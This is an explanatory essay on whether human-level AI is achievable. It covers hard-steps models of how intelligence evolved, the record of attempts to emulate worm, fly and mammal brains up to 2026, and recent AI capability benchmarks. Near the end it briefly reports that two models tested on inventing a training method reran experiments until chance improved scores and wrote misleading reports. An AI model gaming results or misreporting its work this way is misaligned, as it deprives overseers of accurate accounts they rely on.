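With four steps, there is an 89% probability that a planet like Earth has less than a 1 in 10^24 chance of producing intelligence. If the chance is that low, we are probably alone in the observable universe.

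These percentages depend heavily on the longest wait the model allows, because very long waits all fit the dates about equally well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how low that limit would have to be to reverse their conclusion. With three steps, the limit would have to be about 6 billion years to give even odds that the chance of intelligence on a planet like Earth is above 10%. They consider such a low limit unreasonable given how little anyone knows about these steps.

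One argument for much longer waits is that combinations multiply quickly. If a step needs N separate features to arise together, each with two possible forms, a random attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−N). For 100 features, that is about 1 in 10^30. This makes extremely long waits possible in principle, but it isn't evidence that any real step depended on such a combination.

A bigger limitation in applying the model to AI is that its intelligence step runs from the first sexual reproduction to human language, which includes the first animals, the first neurons and all later brains. The model has a single expected wait for this whole stretch, so it can't show whether the difficulty came before or after brains evolved. Difficulty that came before brains would hardly matter to engineers building AI.

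### Conditions that changed late

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he could think of no reason why it would then have taken so long. Mills and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in February 2025, say that geologists can easily think of one: for most of Earth's history, there was too little oxygen for animals like us.

They took the five most popular candidates for hard steps from earlier proposals: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that this roughly even spacing fits the hard-steps model. Each candidate also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it was improbable. They offer three other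 explanations for that:

- **Lost evidence.** A step may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, and if these had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that it had happened twice.
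- **Competition.** The first lineage to take a step may use up the resources that a later one would need. Early photosynthetic bacteria, for example, could have outcompeted any others before they became efficient.
- **Changed conditions.** A step can destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it.

They explain the dates by comparing the oxygen each step needs with the amount in the air at different times. Free oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere only 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it has stayed near its modern level only for about the last 400 million years. The altitude of the highest permanent settlements suggests that people need at least 53% to 59% of the modern amount, and an open fire needs about 88%. A species like ours therefore couldn't have lived for long during the first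 91% of Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves.

This gives a good reason for humans to have arrived late, but it explains some of the other steps less well. Animals may have had enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Oxygen also can't explain when life or photosynthesis began, so Mills and colleagues turn to other explanations that are still disputed, such as oceans that were at first too hot. If the rise in oxygen was itself improbable, human evolution would still have depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology. Mills and colleagues argue that the rise was probably just a matter of time once photosynthesis existed. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they propose testing their alternative by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets.

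Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this explanation in 2021. They assumed that land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen reached a suitable level 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. Both steps then look much faster, which makes short expected waits more probable. Even so, more than 60% of the probability remained on combinations of waits that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance. They also asked why eukaryotic cells and the other steps took so long. In an Overcoming Bias post on the Mills paper, Hanson still thinks that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of the facts he lists about the history of life reasonably well.

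The 2021 test shows that explaining the delay isn't enough to prove that intelligence evolves easily. It doesn't refute Mills and colleagues, because it uses the same very high limit on expected waits.

If oxygen did delay us, though, there were probably few hard steps in the period that matters most for AI. Suppose that intelligence became possible 400 million years ago and would remain possible for another billion years. On planets where it evolves during such a period, it would appear as early as it did here 29% of the time if there was one hard step, 8% if there were two and 2% if there were three. These figures come from Carter's rule that the chance of completing n hard steps within time t grows as t^n. One hard step remains quite plausible, and that step could have been extremely improbable.

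### The early start of life

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) addresses only abiogenesis, the origin of life from nonliving matter. Life appeared soon after the oceans formed, but this alone doesn't prove that life begins easily. If intelligence usually takes billions of years to develop after life begins, only planets where life began early will have observers. Kipping's calculation allows for this.

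It compares two hypotheses, one on which life usually begins quickly and one on which it usually takes much longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime. Kipping also assumes whatever speed for the later evolution of intelligence is least favorable to a fast origin. With the dates that apply to Earth, the odds in favor of a fast origin are then at least

T / (2t)

where T is the length of the habitable period and t is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. T is about 5.3 billion years, and the oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago. The result depends on which evidence of life one accepts:

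| Evidence | Age | Minimum odds for a fast origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fossils of microbial mats in Greenland | 3.7 billion years | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon that may have come from living things | 4.1 billion years | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of the last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 billion years | 13 to 1 |

The last date comes from a 2024 study that compared copies of genes duplicated before that ancestor lived and used fossils to work out how fast the copies had changed.

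If life and intelligence were both hard steps, their dates on a successful planet would look like two random points in the habitable period. The chance that the earlier point, the origin of life, falls in the first 0.2 billion of 5.3 billion years would be about 1 in 13, whereas such an early start is almost certain if life begins quickly.

Kipping treats everything after the origin of life as one stage. If there were n hard steps, including the origin of life, the same reasoning gives odds of T/(nt), or about 5 to 1 for five steps. An early start for life is less surprising when more hard steps have to follow it.

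The result is a likelihood ratio, so it has to be combined with prior odds. Someone who initially thought a slow origin was 1,000 times as likely as a fast one would still favor a slow origin by 77 to 1. Kipping notes that the 4.2-billion-year date is recent and may turn out to be wrong, and that Earth-like conditions may be rare even if life begins easily wherever they exist.

*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) repeats the warning that an early start is not, in general, valid evidence that life begins easily. That is right if the date is not corrected for the selection effect, but Kipping has already made that correction. The remaining dispute is over how many other hard steps there were and how improbable a slow origin was a priori.

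### Which steps would engineers have to repeat?

Even if Kipping is right, it makes little difference to AI, because engineers don't have to create life before they can build a computer. The same is true of most of the other candidates:

| Step | Evidence about its difficulty | Would engineers have to repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Began early, which favors a fast origin | No, computers don't need to be alive |
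| Photosynthesis and oxygen | One surviving origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis | No, power stations can supply the energy |
| Eukaryotic cells | One surviving origin, after about 2 billion years of simpler life | No, chips don't need cells |
| Sexual reproduction | Firm evidence from 1.2 billion years ago | No, a program can combine two designs directly |
| Multicellular animals | Multicellular life evolved often, but animals perhaps only once | No, although a robot would need some kind of body |
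| First nervous systems | Perhaps only one origin | Partly, because AI needs basic parts that can compute and learn |
| Brains like those of crows and octopuses | Several separate origins | Yes, or find another way to get similar abilities |
| Human reasoning and language | No known second origin | Yes |

If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right that intelligent life is extremely rare, human-level AI could still be fairly easy to build. Suppose eukaryotic cells arise on only one living planet in 10^20, but intelligence usually follows. Shulman and Bostrom's premise that intelligence was "non-hard" to evolve would then be false. But nearly all of the difficulty would lie in evolving eukaryotic cells, which an engineer with a working computer doesn't need. For AI, the premise should therefore be about how hard it is to get from simple nervous systems to human intelligence.

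The argument also needs adjusting if neurons were the lucky step, because engineers would need something that does the same job, and evolution's success would give little reason to expect them to find it by searching. But as Shulman points out, they can study and dissect the nervous systems of living animals, so they don't have to find the design from scratch. Shulman and Bostrom consider it possible that scientists have overlooked a subtle property of neurons that could still be an obstacle, although models of single neurons often predict their behavior well.

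### The genetic code and language

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the two greatest barriers were the genetic code and symbolic language, and they think both were hard for the same reason. These barriers are close to the two Carter originally suggested, which were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.

Cells read genes with molecular machinery, but the instructions for building that machinery are in the genes. Neither is much use without the other, so evolution had to develop them together. Prokopenko and colleagues call an evolutionary transition an algorithmic bottleneck if it involves a symbolic code and machinery to interpret it, and the code helps to build or maintain that machinery. In language, words are the code, and speakers who share rules of grammar and meaning interpret them.

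Both transitions also required cooperation. A new word helps only if others understand it, and members of a group can benefit from joint work without doing their share. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that evolution could approach a shared code only along a narrow path, where small errors or cheating might push a population into a stable way of life without one. Honeybees, for instance, dance to tell each other where food is, but they can't put one message inside another or store messages to build up knowledge.

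This is a conjecture, with no estimate of how improbable either transition was. It also implies little about when the transitions happened, because a population might have to cross such a barrier early or not at all. Life could therefore have begun early even if the genetic code was very unlikely to evolve.

Engineers avoid most of this difficulty. Computers already store programs as code and interpret them, and since the 1960s programmers have been writing compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, in the same languages those compilers translate. Engineers also don't have to wait for a population of machines to agree on what words mean, because people have already created thousands of languages and can teach them to a machine. They still need a machine that can learn and use a language. Prokopenko and colleagues distinguish this ability from the chance that a species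 evolves a language, and don't assume that other apes lack the ability. If they are right, human language may have been very unlikely to evolve even though the brain it requires is only a modest improvement on an ape's.

### From apes to humans

The step from clever animals to humans therefore matters most for AI, and it has the least evidence from convergent evolution. Some indirect evidence suggests that it wasn't very hard. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study by Roth and Dicke, which found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. Some other animals use tools, solve problems and follow another's gaze. This is consistent with gradual evolution, but small differences could still conceal an improbable change in how the brain works.

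The speed of the last step is also evidence that it was easy. Shulman dates the first hominids, the family that includes great apes and humans, to between 14 and 18 million years ago. Suppose the last step became possible about 15 million years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. If the step was hard, then on planets where it happened, it would be about equally likely to have happened at any time in that period. The chance that it happened within the first 15 million years would be only about 1.5%, whereas an easy step would usually happen that quickly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly found that very fast transitions, taking tens of millions of years at most, can rule out extremely long expected waits.

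This calculation depends on what the step required. If animals had been clever enough for 200 million years, the chance rises to about 17%, and the evidence against a hard step becomes weak. The calculation also doesn't apply to try-once steps, such as an early brain design that happened to work well at human size.

Language is the most likely hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a theory that human language depends on an operation called merge, which combines two items into a set that can itself be combined with others. This lets people build sentences inside sentences. If the ability required several genetic changes that brought no benefit until they were all present, evolving it might have taken enormous luck. Others, including Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, think language evolved gradually because each improvement was useful.

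Even if merge, the operation of combining two items into a set, was hard to evolve, it takes only one line of code to program. It is harder to build a system that uses such combinations to understand and reason about the world. A large brain also requires energy and years of parental care, which may have prevented many species from evolving one, but a company can pay for more electricity and training if it expects the machine to be useful.

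Shulman notes that if there was no hard step between apes and humans, human-level AI might arrive with little warning after AI reaches the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee.

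## Attempts to emulate brains, 2008–2026

The emulation argument depends on whether people can measure a brain well enough to rebuild it in software, not on how hard intelligence was to evolve. Researchers have been trying to emulate the brains of small animals, and their record is the best evidence about Chalmers's premise that people will be able to emulate the human brain before long.

### The 2008 roadmap

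Sandberg and Bostrom wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop in Oxford in 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what an emulation would take. They divided the work into three parts:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them through a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers across (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), so the participants thought each point in the scan should cover about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers.
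2. Interpreting the scan. Software traces every neuron through the images, finds its synapses, works out what type of cell it is and estimates the numbers a model needs, such as the strength of each synapse.
3. Simulating. A computer runs the resulting model together with a simulated body and surroundings. The body and surroundings should take less than 10^15 FLOP/s, which is little compared with most estimates for the brain.

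The computing power for the third part depends on how much detail the model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail and estimate the cost of eight of them:

| What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s for a human brain | When $1 million would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| Each neuron's pulses and the state of its synapses | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
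| Voltages, currents and ion concentrations in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
| Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 2063–2119 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

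The earlier date in each row assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper as fast as it had for supercomputers, and the later date uses the slower trend for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could buy the same power 11 to 19 years sooner. (The second row contains a small slip. It assumes 10^15 synapses, ten operations for each and a thousand updates a second, which comes to 10^19 FLOP/s.)

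In an informal poll, most participants expected the answer to lie between the second and fourth rows, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need to track protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the third row is detailed enough, computers should be able to run a human brain before mid-century.

Their slower hardware trend has held up fairly well. It implied that $1 billion would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2023, while the faster trend implied 2008. The supercomputer El Capitan passed that speed in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a leading supercomputer at about $600 million.

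In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a machine would need to do everything the brain can do, by any method. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. His central figure is ten times Moravec's estimate from the retina and equal to the lowest figure in the roadmap's table. Even his high figure is below the one in the table's third row.

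The two estimates are compatible because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's way of working, however roundabout, while Carlsmith's machine only has to get the same results. If both are about right, copying the brain at the level of voltages and currents takes millions of times more computation than its abilities require. In exchange, people would not have to understand how the brain produces those abilities.

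### The worm

A connectome alone isn't enough for an emulation, so Zanichelli and colleagues judge progress by what researchers have recorded from living brains as well as what they have mapped and simulated:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About half | Crawling toward a chemical |
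| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% | Eye movements, holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Roughly the upper third of the brain | Feeding and grooming circuits, motion vision |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | About 100 with one probe | Networks of the right size with mostly guessed wiring |

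A team published the first connectome, that of the roundworm, in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed images with colored pens. The team had to combine slices from several worms. Later maps of individual worms showed that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

Forty years after that first map, nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but signals pass only from its neurons to its body. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals pass in both directions. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags toward an attractive chemical as real worms do. Its builders adjusted the strengths of its synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than measuring them. It lacks more than half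 of a real worm's neurons and nearly all of its other behaviors, such as sleeping, looking for mates and learning which smells go with food.

The obstacle is a lack of measurements. To record from many neurons at once, researchers usually use calcium imaging, in which engineered proteins glow when a neuron is active. One of the largest worm studies followed about 150 neurons in the head for 16 minutes at a time, taking fewer than two readings a second. Direct electrical measurements exist for only a few of the worm's neurons.

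The connectome was also a poor guide to what the neurons do. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from the ones the connectome suggested, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. These chemicals include neuropeptides, of which the worm makes more than 300, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

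The worm is therefore evidence against the idea that mapping a brain's wiring is most of the work of emulating it. It is less clear that larger animals will be proportionally harder to emulate, because most of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of pulses, and the worm relies unusually heavily on chemicals that bypass synapses.

### Zebrafish and flies

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can image nearly its whole brain under a microscope while it is alive. In one experiment they recorded more than 70,000 neurons for two hours as the fish tried to swim in response to moving patterns, and they plan to publish the connectome of the same fish. No other vertebrate has both kinds of data for almost its entire brain. But they measured activity only about once a second, and the fastest neurons are roughly a hundred times too fast for calcium imaging to follow.

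Models of the fish's brain each cover a single circuit. In 2024 Vishwanathan and colleagues modeled about 3,000 neurons that control the eyes, using the wiring of one fish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This supports the idea that structure reveals function, though scientists already understood what this circuit does.

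The fruit fly has the best maps. The FlyWire project published the connectome of a female's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and correcting it took about 33 person-years. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a connectome of a male's entire central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*. It has about 166,000 neurons, including some 33,000 in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Earlier maps of the brain and the cord came from different flies. With both from one animal, researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes through the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

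The strongest evidence that a connectome can predict behavior comes from a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates over 127,000 neurons from FlyWire, all following the same simple rule. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome, and used earlier predictions of each neuron's transmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the model. They set it using a known response, in which neurons that taste sugar activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

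They then switched neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. The model leaves out details such as the shapes of neurons and their chemistry, and it would probably have failed badly if those details mattered much in those circuits.

Success there doesn't show that the same shortcuts would work for a whole fly. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also can't learn, and it leaves out most of the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, for example when a fly is hungry or has just lost a fight.

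### Mice and people

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated than a fish's, so the same methods would actually cost more. To map a human brain for $10 billion, the cost would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron.

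Most of the expense comes from correcting mistakes. When researchers mapped a cubic millimeter of human cortex in 2024, experts needed over 3.5 hours to correct each neuron and had finished only 104 of about 16,000 cells when the map was released. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take around 150 million person-years. Better software will remove much of this work, and the latest programs make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds. Another approach gives each neuron its own combination of proteins so that a computer can match up its fragments. Imaging the whole brain within ten years would also take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

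These costs should fall, because preserved tissue doesn't change and technicians can take as long as they like to image it. Recording from living brains has harder limits. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimeters of a mouse's brain. During operations on people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

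To emulate a human brain, researchers will have to infer how its neurons behave from what they can see in dead tissue. There is some evidence that they can. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that a synapse's strength in the mouse cortex can be reliably estimated from its size. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working out such rules in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to mammals. Nobody knows how well rules learned from these animals will hold for humans.

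### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large European projects tried to simulate mammal brains before anyone had mapped much of their wiring. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005, and in 2009 he said that a team could build a human brain within ten years.

Blue Brain's largest published model covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team placed 60 types of neuron at realistic densities and adjusted their electrical properties until they behaved like cells in the laboratory. Because the team didn't know which neurons were connected in a real rat, they put possible connections wherever the branches of two neurons came close enough, then removed most of them to match the measured density of synapses.

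The finished model had realistic spontaneous activity, responded to simulated whisker movements on the right timescale, and reproduced the results of some experiments in which researchers had switched off particular neurons. Critics such as the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac pointed out that its wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense. A rat's memory of a maze depends on specific connections, so a model with randomly selected plausible connections can't contain that memory.

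Realistic activity is also weak evidence that a model's inner workings are right, because very different settings of its neurons and synapses can produce nearly the same overall activity. When thousands of quantities are unmeasured, a team can usually find values that fit.

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to start, ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 against its management and narrow aims, and the project moved away from the goal of simulating a whole brain. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain and a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, but no brain emulation. Both projects developed methods that others still use, but Markram's ten-year forecast was far too optimistic.

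### Why data limit progress more than hardware

Computers can already run networks as large as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/65 to 1/119 of natural speed. The hardware was nearly adequate, but they had no map of a real brain's wiring. They instead used brain scans of living people to estimate how many connections run between blocks of tissue three millimeters wide, since such scans can't show which neuron connects to which. The team then adjusted the model to match brain activity from the same kind of scan, and its output correlated moderately well with how people rated emotional pictures.

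Hardware is hardly an obstacle to emulating smaller animals' brains, and a single modern chip can handle a worm's or a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one chip can supply, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven of the highest-memory chips. If human neurons need as much computation and memory as mouse neurons, a human brain would need between 3×10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The supercomputer El Capitan has more than enough of both, but moving data between its chips could still slow the emulation a lot. Every two years, processors have become about three times faster, while the connections between them have improved by a factor of only 1.4.

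These estimates assume simple neurons, or neurons divided into five parts, and leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. An emulation built to this standard could not retain anything it learned for more than a few seconds, so it would not be human-level AI. Tracking the chemistry behind learning as well could raise the computing power required toward the figure in the roadmap's fourth row, which is about a hundred million times higher.

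To find out how much detail matters, and so which of these estimates is right, researchers have to build models at several levels of detail and check them against a living animal. That takes experiments that switch neurons on and off, as well as recordings and wiring from the same individual, which very few datasets contain. More computing power can't replace this evidence. Learning a model from recordings alone, without biological assumptions, takes even more data. One group trained neural networks on the activity of 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead. Their results suggest that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

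### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated fly walking around a virtual world. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had combined three published works: a fly brain connectome, a model of part of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a detailed model of the fly's body.

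None of these pieces specifies how signals from the brain should move the legs. To connect them, Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to increase its score. This network learned to make the body walk like a fly.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, objected that a random network attached to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly. Eon hadn't published the details of its method, so nobody outside the company could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Turaga also pointed out that connectome models in general leave out the electrical properties of neurons and the chemicals that adjust their signals.

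Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, built the 2024 model of feeding and grooming and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. He largely accepted the criticism, telling The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that Turaga's worry was justified. They connected the brain of a worm to the body of a fly.

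Their simulated brain had the worm's 302 neurons, with the strength of each connection based on the number of synapses in the connectome. The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported its position and movement, and 42 motors in its six legs. Brunton and colleagues connected the fly's sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then added an artificial neural network that converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. They trained only this network, by rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

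The creature walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The worm's connectome contributed a varied, repeating pattern of activity, which the trained network learned to turn into steps. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, though they don't report trying one. eLife's editors found the evidence for the main claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

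The sphinx matters for claims like Eon's because its body walks even though nothing inside it works like a fly. We would also expect the body to walk if a model reproduced what happens inside a fly's nervous system. Realistic walking is therefore about equally likely whether or not a model is an emulation, so by Bayes' rule, a video of a walking fly should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the model is one.

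Other tests separate the two cases much better. Researchers can turn off a neuron in the model and the same neuron in an animal, and see whether both change in the same way. Shiu's 2024 model passed many such tests, but they can't be applied to the sphinx because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory also suggests replacing the connectome with a random network. If the behavior stays the same, the connectome wasn't responsible for it.

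The same problem would arise with a supposed emulation of a person. If engineers trained part of the system to talk like her, a convincing conversation would show that the training had worked, but it would be weak evidence that they had copied her brain. Even if the system counted as human-level AI, it wouldn't support the premise that people can emulate brains.

### Will people be able to emulate the brain?

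Nothing in this record suggests that emulation is impossible in principle. The main scientific risk Sandberg and Bostrom identified is that the brain might have no scale separation, in which case no model coarser than single molecules would behave correctly. The fly results are mildly encouraging, because very simple neurons were enough to predict what two circuits do. A validated emulation of a whole animal would be much better evidence, and even the worm's 302 neurons haven't provided one. (Philosophical objections, such as the claim that a nonphysical mind moves the neurons, are a separate matter.)

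Whether people will manage it within decades is much less certain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem into scanning a brain and "functionalization," which means turning the scan into a working model. People can extrapolate the trend in scanning because its price is falling and its target is known, but functionalization has no such trend. A mouse's brain is about 500 times larger than a fly's, and a human's is about 1,200 times larger than a mouse's. Researchers have yet to turn a complete scan of any of these brains into a complete working model.

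Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when brain emulation would arrive. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it picked a level of detail (usually near the roadmap's third row), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a trend in computing power, and dates by which scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived when the last requirement was met.

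Assuming emulation eventually arrives, Sandberg's model gives a 50% chance that it does so before 2064, a 25% chance before 2053 and a 25% chance after 2080. The chance before 2040 is 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg stressed that the inputs were largely his own guesses. He left out the possibility that nobody can work out how to turn a scan into a model, because he saw no way to estimate its probability.

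In the twelve years since his forecast, neuroscience has come to look more likely than hardware to be the bottleneck. When he used a different set of data on computing costs, neuroscience was the last requirement met in 51% of the successful cases, but the median date moved only to 2059. The bottleneck matters more for how much warning people would get. If hardware is the limit, they will see working emulations of mice years before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience is the limit, a breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already fast enough to run many copies at once.

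Other experts' dates vary widely. The roadmap's "before mid-century" estimate was only for the computing power. Hanson expected human-level machines within a century or so if emulation works out, and Chalmers's cautious timetable put a complete emulation at about 2300. Chalmers's premise only requires success within centuries, and the record since 2008 is consistent with that. The record gives much less support to predictions of a human emulation by 2050, since researchers would have to progress from an incomplete emulation of a worm to a complete emulation of a human in 24 years.

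The pace so far may be a poor guide, however, because very few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on brain emulation. They expect that a comprehensive program to emulate a mouse brain would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion, and that success would probably attract massive investment in emulating the human brain.

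## What trained AI systems add to the two arguments

Companies build the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent first adjusts these numbers until the network predicts human text well, and further training then rewards it for completing tasks. This process does not copy a brain or replay evolution. The network's connections did not come from a connectome, and even the largest known training run used only a tiny fraction of the evolution anchor's computation.

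If a trained AI system reached human level, it would establish the conclusion both arguments share, that human-level AI is achievable, even if nobody ever emulated a worm's brain or repeated natural selection. A system that only comes close to human level still affects how much each premise matters.

### How close they are to human level

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newest model in that series, compared with 17.9% to 21.3% for three other recent models.

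Whether 41.3% is close to human level depends on which humans the system is compared with. Few people could complete most of these projects, so an average person would probably score far lower. But Shulman and Bostrom's definition requires a system to match humans in virtually all domains. If that means people who work in those domains, a system that falls short on 59% of the projects is well below human level.

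Fable 5.2 also scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, when it can use tools such as web search. Hardly anyone could match that score. On a simulated robotics test, the model scores 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

The systems do worse at some things that ordinary people do well. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, which suggests that AI struggles to learn from experience, whereas most people get better at a board game by playing it. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models were winning over 90% of runs of Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, at its base difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat it. This shows how fast new models are improving, but not that any single model improves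 with practice. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate that work.

On this evidence, AI outperforms an average person on a large share of the cognitive tasks people do on computers, but not yet on nearly all cognitive tasks. The remaining gap is hard to express as a single number. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

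### Can AI invent a training method?

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI can do original AI research. They chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen it to find something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access.

Neither model came close to matching the human method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, but its own method made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading reports. Newer models that had probably read the original paper also failed to match the human method fully, so part of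 the difficulty was carrying out the idea, not just having it.

Other tests gave similar results. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. None found a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the rest. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research problems.

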